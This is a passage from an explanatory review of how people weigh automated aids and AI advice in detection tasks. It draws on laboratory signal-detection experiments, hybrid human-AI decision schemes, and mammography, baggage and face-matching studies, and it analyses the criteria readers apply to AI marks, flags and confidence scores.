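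Other experiments in the same review found little or no benefit from graded alerts. In one, graded alerts improved decisions when the aid gave many false alarms but not when it missed many signals. In another, people relied more on yes-or-no alerts than on graded ones. In Swanson's own comparison of equally sensitive aids, all improved detection, but the advantage of the graded ones was only a trend.

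The way an aid displays its certainty seems to matter little. Bartlett and McCarley (2019), in *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, again used the colored dots and the 93% reliable aid. In two experiments, the aid gave its answer with a raw number for the strength of its evidence, a likelihood ratio, or a confidence rating. In a third, it showed its confidence in words, either alone or with a visual scale. Performance was similar across formats and close to the predictions of some of the least efficient strategies.

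The likelihood ratio is the most revealing of these formats because people don't have to derive it from error rates. Participants who saw it did no better than the others, probably because they still had no comparable number for their own impression of the dots.

The quality of the confidence scores may matter more than their format. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li and Steyvers (2025) studied how well an AI's confidence separates its correct answers from its incorrect ones. Their theory assumes that a person follows the AI whenever its answer is more likely to be right than their own. Suppose the person is right 70% of the time on every question. One AI is right 75% of the time, and its confidence is higher for a randomly chosen correct answer than for a randomly chosen incorrect one 86% of the time. Another AI is right 80% of the time, but its confidence is higher for the correct answer in only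 64% of such pairs. By their formula, the person reaches about 84% accuracy with the first AI and 81% with the second. The person does better with the less accurate AI because its confidence is a better guide to when not to follow it.

Li and Steyvers had 110 people name the most common color among moving dots with help from an automated aid. People made better decisions when the aid's confidence scores better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. This is consistent with the findings on format, since Bartlett and McCarley changed how the aid's certainty was presented, while Li and Steyvers changed how informative the scores were. But Li and Steyvers compared good scores with poor ones, so some of the difference could come from poor scores misleading people. In that case, good scores might add little to an answer given without a score.

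A cue may need only a few levels to be useful. Agarwal and colleagues compared the model's full probability with a three-level "stoplight" version (likely false, uncertain or likely true). People were about equally accurate with either version, and more accurate than without help.

### Combining the judgments outside the observer's head

If people combine two sources badly, software can combine them instead. Suppose an inspector with d' = 2 rates each part before seeing the lamp of an automated aid that is right 93% of the time. Half the parts are faulty, and misses and false alarms are equally bad. The inspector rates a part clearly faulty or clearly intact if its appearance favors that answer by at least 13 to 1, and unclear otherwise. The software follows the inspector on clear parts and the lamp on unclear ones. This gives 94.7% accuracy, which matches that of an ideal observer who sees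 the lamp first, without requiring the inspector to adjust a threshold.

The rating has to include a middle category. If the inspector could only answer "faulty" or "intact", the software's best policy would be to follow the lamp every time, for an accuracy of 93%. Agarwal and colleagues point out that people who know a system will weigh their judgment against an AI's may exaggerate it to get their way. An organization would therefore need to check ratings against outcomes and adjust the boundaries.

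Agarwal and colleagues favor letting the AI decide the cases on which it is confident and having people decide the rest. In their fact-checking experiment, this worked about equally well whether or not people saw the AI's probability for the cases they received. The benefit of dividing the cases depends on the quality of the AI, however. When the researchers estimated the results for a much newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the best division was only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything.

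Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, tested a "hybrid confirmation tree", in which a person and an AI judge each case independently. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. The researchers simulated this method with more than 41,000 existing human judgments from ten datasets, on tasks that ranged from classifying reviews to detecting manipulated videos. They compared its decisions with those of people who had received the AI's advice.

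The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, with a pooled gain estimated at 4.45 points. Seeing the aid's answer first would never make an ideal observer less accurate, so the result reflects how people use advice.

The difference arises when the first person and the AI disagree, which happened in about a third of cases. The AI was right in about 62% of those disagreements.

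| When person and AI disagree | Person who receives advice | Independent tiebreaker |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer matches the AI's when the AI is right | 34% | 71% |
| Final answer matches the AI's when the AI is wrong | 20% | 53% |
| Disagreements resolved correctly | 52% | 62% |

If the first two rows are treated as hit and false-alarm rates, the d' for separating right from wrong AI answers is almost the same for people with advice (0.43) and tiebreakers (0.48), so the gain comes mainly from a change in criterion. People who have already formed an opinion need a lot of persuading to give it up, while a tiebreaker has no earlier answer to defend. Berger and colleagues name both poor discrimination and too little reliance as reasons why advice fails, and these averages suggest that correcting the under-reliance accounts for most of the tree's advantage.

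Always siding with the AI would also have resolved about 62% of the disagreements correctly. On average, the tree was about as accurate as the AI alone, though it did better in some datasets and worse in others. Its advantage over full automation is that a person has independently approved every answer. But it requires more work than advice, since 22% to 49% of cases needed a second person, depending on the dataset. The gain over advice might be smaller if the advised person also got a second opinion.

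How well the tree works also depends on the tiebreaker's skill. In the five datasets that allowed the comparison, people using the tree did 5.6 to 17 percentage points better than people working with advice when the tiebreaker was among the best third of judges, but 1 to 3.3 points worse when the tiebreaker was among the worst third. The tree also did worse than advice with explanations in three of 16 comparisons, all of which involved spotting fake hotel reviews, a task on which people working alone were right only 51% of the time.

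## What happens in medical and security screening?

Radiologists and people doing simulated security checks usually give automated cues too little weight, as participants in simpler laboratory tasks do. This evidence is harder to interpret than results from the simpler tasks. Signals are rare, so researchers need either thousands of images or a test set with an unnaturally high share of signals, which changes the best criteria. Observers also have to search each image, so they can miss a cancer because they never looked at it rather than because their criterion was too strict. The cue often marks a location, so it can correctly indicate that an image contains a signal but mark the wrong place.

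### Marks on simulated mammograms

In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022), students searched real mammograms, some with a cancer digitally added. In each condition, 100 of the 1,000 images contained a cancer. A red box, like the marks that computer-aided detection software draws for radiologists, appeared on 80 of these 100 images and on 225 of the 900 normal ones. On 20 of those 80 cancer images, the box was in the wrong place.

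Counted per image, H is 80% and F is 25%. The observer should therefore lower ln β by 1.2 when a box appears and raise it by 1.3 when none does. A box raises the chance of cancer only from 10% to 26%. As with flagged bank transactions, a box alone is therefore weak grounds for a "yes" unless misses are much worse than false alarms.

The students' cutoffs differed in the right direction. They were strictest for images without a box, more lenient for incorrect boxes and most lenient for correct ones. The students couldn't know whether a box was correct, so they couldn't have chosen separate cutoffs for correct and incorrect boxes. Those two cutoffs probably differ because a box around a cancer makes the cancer easier to find, which raises the hit rate for those images.

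The comparison between incorrect boxes and no boxes is more revealing, because a box in the wrong place doesn't help anyone find the cancer. Students still missed fewer cancers on images with an incorrect box than on images without a box. They also gave more false alarms on normal images when a box was present. Both results fit a more lenient criterion when there is a box. However, the students only had to say whether the image contained a cancer, so some of their hits may have come from mistaking the boxed area for one.

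### What an unmarked cancer shows

Even an ideal observer would miss more unmarked cancers with the software than without it, because the absence of a mark is evidence against cancer. Kunar attributes the high miss rate for these cancers to over-reliance on the software, but some increase would occur without over-reliance. Suppose that an observer with d' = 2 treats the mark as a cue about the whole image, and that a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm. The best unaided cutoff is then zero. With the software, it is −0.58 for images with a mark and 0.66 for the rest.

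| Errors per 1,000 images | Without the software | With the software |
|---|---|---|
| Missed cancers, image with a box | 13 of 80 | 5 of 80 |
| Missed cancers, image without a box | 3 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| False alarms, image with a box | 36 of 225 | 76 of 225 |
| False alarms, image without a box | 107 of 675 | 33 of 675 |

The software more than doubles the observer's misses among unmarked cancers, but total misses fall from 16 to 12 and false alarms from 143 to 109. Extra misses on unmarked images are therefore a sign of over-reliance only if they exceed what the aid's accuracy justifies. To test this, a researcher needs the observer's miss rate without the aid, the false-alarm rate on unmarked normal images, and the aid's own error rates. If misses rise but false alarms on unmarked images don't fall, the observer is probably searching less carefully rather than demanding more evidence.

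Studies of older software compare aided with unaided reading. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues report in *Computer Aided Detection* that British breast screening readers using the software detected 33% of the cancers on mammograms where it had placed no marks. A similar group reading the same mammograms without the software detected 54%. If both groups were equally sensitive, the first group's cutoff was 0.54 stricter.

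The software's makers intended the marks only to draw attention, and warned users not to dismiss a finding because it was unmarked. But readers used the marks as evidence, judging marked areas more suspicious and unmarked ones less so. An ideal observer would do the same despite the warning. However, Alberdi and colleagues had deliberately included many cancers that the software missed. A criterion for unmarked areas that suited ordinary screening, where few such areas are cancerous, would have been too strict for this test.

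In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) asked 10 readers from Britain's national breast screening program to judge 60 mammograms, first without AI and then, six weeks later, with it. For cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity dropped from 71% to 39%. But in this test set, the AI detected only 26 of 40 cancers (65%) and wrongly marked 14 of 20 normal mammograms (70%). Because it marked normal mammograms slightly more often than cancers, the readers would have done best to shift their criteria very little in response to it.

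Of the normal mammograms that the AI wrongly marked, readers correctly passed a median of 39% with the AI, compared with 21% without it, so they were not simply following its marks. With the AI, they were less willing to recall women for further tests, both when it missed a cancer and when it marked a healthy breast. This looks like a generally stricter criterion, but everyone read without the AI first, so it could partly be an effect of the second reading.

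The scores next to the marks may be another explanation. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which the AI placed three marks, with suspicion scores of 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of the 10 readers had marked a suspicious area on it without the AI, but only two did so with the AI. A mark with a low score can be evidence against cancer, in which case it should make the reader's criterion stricter.

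### Showing the marks before or after a first look

Kunar's students responded differently depending on whether the mark came before or after their own search, although an ideal observer would reach the same decision either way. In the first experiment, they either saw the boxes immediately or could ask for them after giving a first answer. When the boxes were optional, the students asked for them on only 34% of the images. They missed 32% of cancers, compared with 26% when the boxes appeared immediately, but their false-alarm rate was 17% instead of 30%. Overall sensitivity did not differ between the two conditions.

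In the second experiment, students who had to give a first answer always saw the boxes afterwards and could change their minds. They missed 21% of cancers, compared with 29% when the boxes appeared immediately, with no significant increase in false alarms. The improvement came from cancers outside the box, which students found more often if they had searched the image before the box appeared. When the box was correct, they missed 11% of cancers with the delay and 6% without it. Kunar suggests that they were reluctant to abandon their first answer, like the people who received AI advice in the study by Berger and colleagues.

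Requiring a first look may also have a drawback that these results don't show. Kunar cites an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues in which people examined less of an image at first if they knew that marks would follow. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that readers might also pass more of the doubtful images at first, expecting the software to catch mistakes. The software would then affect their criterion before it had marked anything.

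AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that, in an experiment by Pesapane and colleagues, radiologists followed deliberately incorrect AI advice about as often when it came before their own reading (36% of cases) as when it came after (34%). Showing heatmaps with the advice roughly halved both figures. Neither figure shows on its own that the radiologists trusted the AI too much, since even an ideal observer sometimes follows a good aid when it is wrong. Whether they did depends on how often they followed correct advice and how reliable the AI usually was.

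### Baggage and faces

Searching seems to make people use aids less efficiently. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* reports that people looking for knives in colored X-ray images of bags, with help from a 93% reliable aid, performed about as well as if they had deferred to the aid half the time. Their efficiency was far lower than in an earlier, more abstract task. Changing how common the knives were made little difference, so rarity alone probably doesn't explain the shortfall.

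An aid can even make people worse at searching. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, had 45 novices look for guns and knives in X-ray images. The novices could see only a small part of each image at a time, through a window they moved with the mouse, and had five or ten seconds to answer. In half the trials, an 85% reliable aid first showed them a red or green cue. Overall, they did worse with the aid than without it.

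Rieger and colleagues attribute this to the aid's moderate reliability, but an ideal observer would still have benefited from the aid. In each block of 60 images, half of which contained a weapon, the aid missed one weapon and gave eight false alarms. A green cue was therefore right 22 times out of 23, so observers should have raised ln β by 3.1 after a green cue but lowered it by only 1.3 after a red one. Someone who gave the two colors equal weight would have made poor use of the green cues, which were more informative.

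The pattern extends to identity checks. *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues, 2024) reanalyzed five experiments in which people matched pairs of faces with help from facial recognition software. They consistently did worse than the software alone, and their performance was closest to that of the least efficient strategy the researchers compared.

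### How far radiologists' estimates move

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) measured how much weight professionals give to an AI. In their experiment, 227 radiologists estimated the probability of disease from chest X-rays, with and without seeing the AI's estimates. The researchers measured accuracy against the average opinion of five specialists. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average.

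Some of the radiologists judged the same patients both with and without the AI. From their answers, Agarwal and colleagues estimated two weights, b and d, in the formula:

log odds with the AI = b × (log likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction) + d × (log odds without the AI)

An observer who combined the evidence by Bayes' theorem would have b = d = 1. In the latest version of the paper (November 2025), the best-fitting model has b = 0.26 and d = 0.87. A prediction that should have multiplied the odds of disease by 10 therefore multiplied them by only 1.8.

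These weights imply that a radiologist who decides from the combined odds shifts the criterion for their own evidence by b/d, or about 30%, of the shift the simple rule requires. That is near the bottom of the 29% to 100% range in the laboratory tasks.

The best-fitting model also assumes that radiologists treat the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both are based on the same X-ray. This can move estimates in the wrong direction. When the AI put the probability of disease between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised their estimates on average, while the correct calculation would have lowered them. A prediction of 30% can be reassuring to a radiologist who has already noticed a worrying shadow, because the AI analyzed the same shadow and still gave only 30%. It may seem like evidence of disease, though, if the disease is much rarer than that.

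In 21.5% of assessments, the AI's prediction favored one answer when taken alone and the opposite answer after allowing for what the radiologist already knew. In these cases, seeing the prediction made the radiologists' estimates worse by an average of 4 percentage points. In another 25%, the prediction was at least as informative as it seemed, and the estimates improved by 11 points. In the remaining cases, the prediction was less informative than it seemed, and the estimates worsened by 3 points.

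When Agarwal and colleagues instead assumed that radiologists allow fully for shared information, the weight on the AI rose to 0.49. That is still only half the correct weight, and this model fitted the answers much less well. Radiologists therefore seem both to give the AI too little weight and to count shared information twice. Telling them to trust the AI more would correct the first mistake but could worsen the second, because they would also give more weight to information they had already counted.

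*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* reports a similar comparison for mammograms. Half of its 758 examinations were from women with cancer. Without AI, radiologists flagged 84% of the cancers and correctly passed 67% of the healthy women. With AI, they flagged 78% and passed 85%, while the AI alone flagged 69% and passed 96%. The AI therefore raised the radiologists' d' from about 1.4 to 1.8, still below its own d' of 2.2.

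The same study shows how much a test set can affect criteria. Radiologists working without AI flagged 59% of the examinations in the test, while the original screening radiologists had flagged only 34% of them. Flagging more examinations is appropriate in the test because cancer is far more common there than in screening, but a cutoff measured in such a test may not apply in a clinic.

### Recall decisions in working programs

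Radiologists were already overruling the previous generation of software. Nishikawa, Schmidt and Linver (2012), in *Clinically missed cancer*, found that computer marks helped radiologists reduce errors, but that radiologists ignored more than two thirds of the marks. They had some reason to be skeptical, since most women screened have no cancer, yet the tool that Alberdi and colleagues studied averaged about two marks per case in one evaluation.

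Clinical trials of newer AI mostly report how well radiologists and AI perform together. In MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI-supported mammography, radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026). According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, the AI also reduced reading work by 44%, with little change in how many women the program recalled.

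These results measure how well readers and AI perform together, but they don't reveal the readers' criteria. Many pairs of criteria produce the same joint hit rate, so learning about the criteria requires splitting the recall decisions by the AI's output.

Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, did this for 54,991 women in another Swedish trial. Two radiologists and an AI system each read every mammogram. If any of them flagged it, a consensus discussion was held to decide whether to recall the woman.

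| Who flagged the mammogram | Mammograms | Recalled | Cancer among those recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 14.2% | 3.4% |
| AI only | 1,886 | 4.6% | 22% |
| Two radiologists, not the AI | 629 | 57.2% | 2.5% |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 38.6% | 25% |
| AI and both radiologists | 484 | 82.6% | 34% |

The discussions led to recall three times as often when one radiologist had flagged the case as when only the AI had, but women recalled after the AI's flag were over six times as likely to have cancer as those recalled after a radiologist's. Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* reports that the difference was still fourfold for invasive cancers alone.

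The absence of an AI flag was also informative. Among the recalled women, 18 of the 623 whose mammograms the AI had not flagged had cancer (3%), compared with 217 of the 730 whose mammograms it had flagged (30%). Yet the consensus discussions led to recall for more than half of the women whom both radiologists had flagged but the AI had not. Similarly, students in the rectangle experiment often overruled an almost conclusive green signal.

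The percentages do not measure the criteria directly, because they include clear cases as well as borderline ones. If every recall required the same probability of cancer, borderline cases would be equally likely to be cancer regardless of who or what flagged them, but the overall percentages could still differ. For example, a group with a few obvious cancers and many obviously healthy women would have a low recall rate and a high share of cancers among those recalled, even without any bias against the AI. The gap is large enough that the AI's flags were probably held to a stricter standard, but confirming this would require following up the women whom the program did not recall.

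*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) compared radiologists who could see the AI's output with radiologists who could not. The study followed 461,818 women in Germany. The AI analyzed every examination and tagged 57% of them "normal", but radiologists saw the tags only if they chose to use a particular viewer.

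The screening program detected cancer in 45 of the 262,055 women with a "normal" tag, or about 1 in 5,800, compared with 1 in 160 among all women. Based on these detection rates, a "normal" tag should raise ln β by about 3.6. Yet the program recalled 12.3 of every 1,000 women with this tag when at least one radiologist used the viewer, compared with 10.8 when neither did. If seeing the tag had led radiologists to require stronger evidence for recall, the recall rate should have been lower with the viewer.

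The comparison isn't randomized, because radiologists chose when to use the viewer. In 59% of the AI-supported screenings, only one of the two readers used it. Radiologists using the viewer spent less time on examinations tagged "normal", a median of 16 seconds compared with 30 seconds for those with no tag or alert. They may have trusted the tag enough to look more briefly, but these examinations may also have been easier.

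Radiologists responded more clearly to alarms. If a radiologist judged an examination normal but the AI rated it highly suspicious, the German system displayed an alert with a prompt to reconsider. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of 2,233 such alerts, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. The recall rate was 24% after an alert, compared with 4.6% after AI-only flags in the Swedish trial. But the German alerts covered only the most suspicious 1.5% of examinations, while the Swedish AI flagged 5.5%, and an observer should usually shift the criterion further for a rarer alarm.

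Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if the program had cleared every examination it tagged "normal" without a radiologist reading it. Recalls would have been 15% lower than in the group without AI support, and cancer detection 16.7% higher, almost the same as the 17.6% increase that radiologists achieved with AI support.
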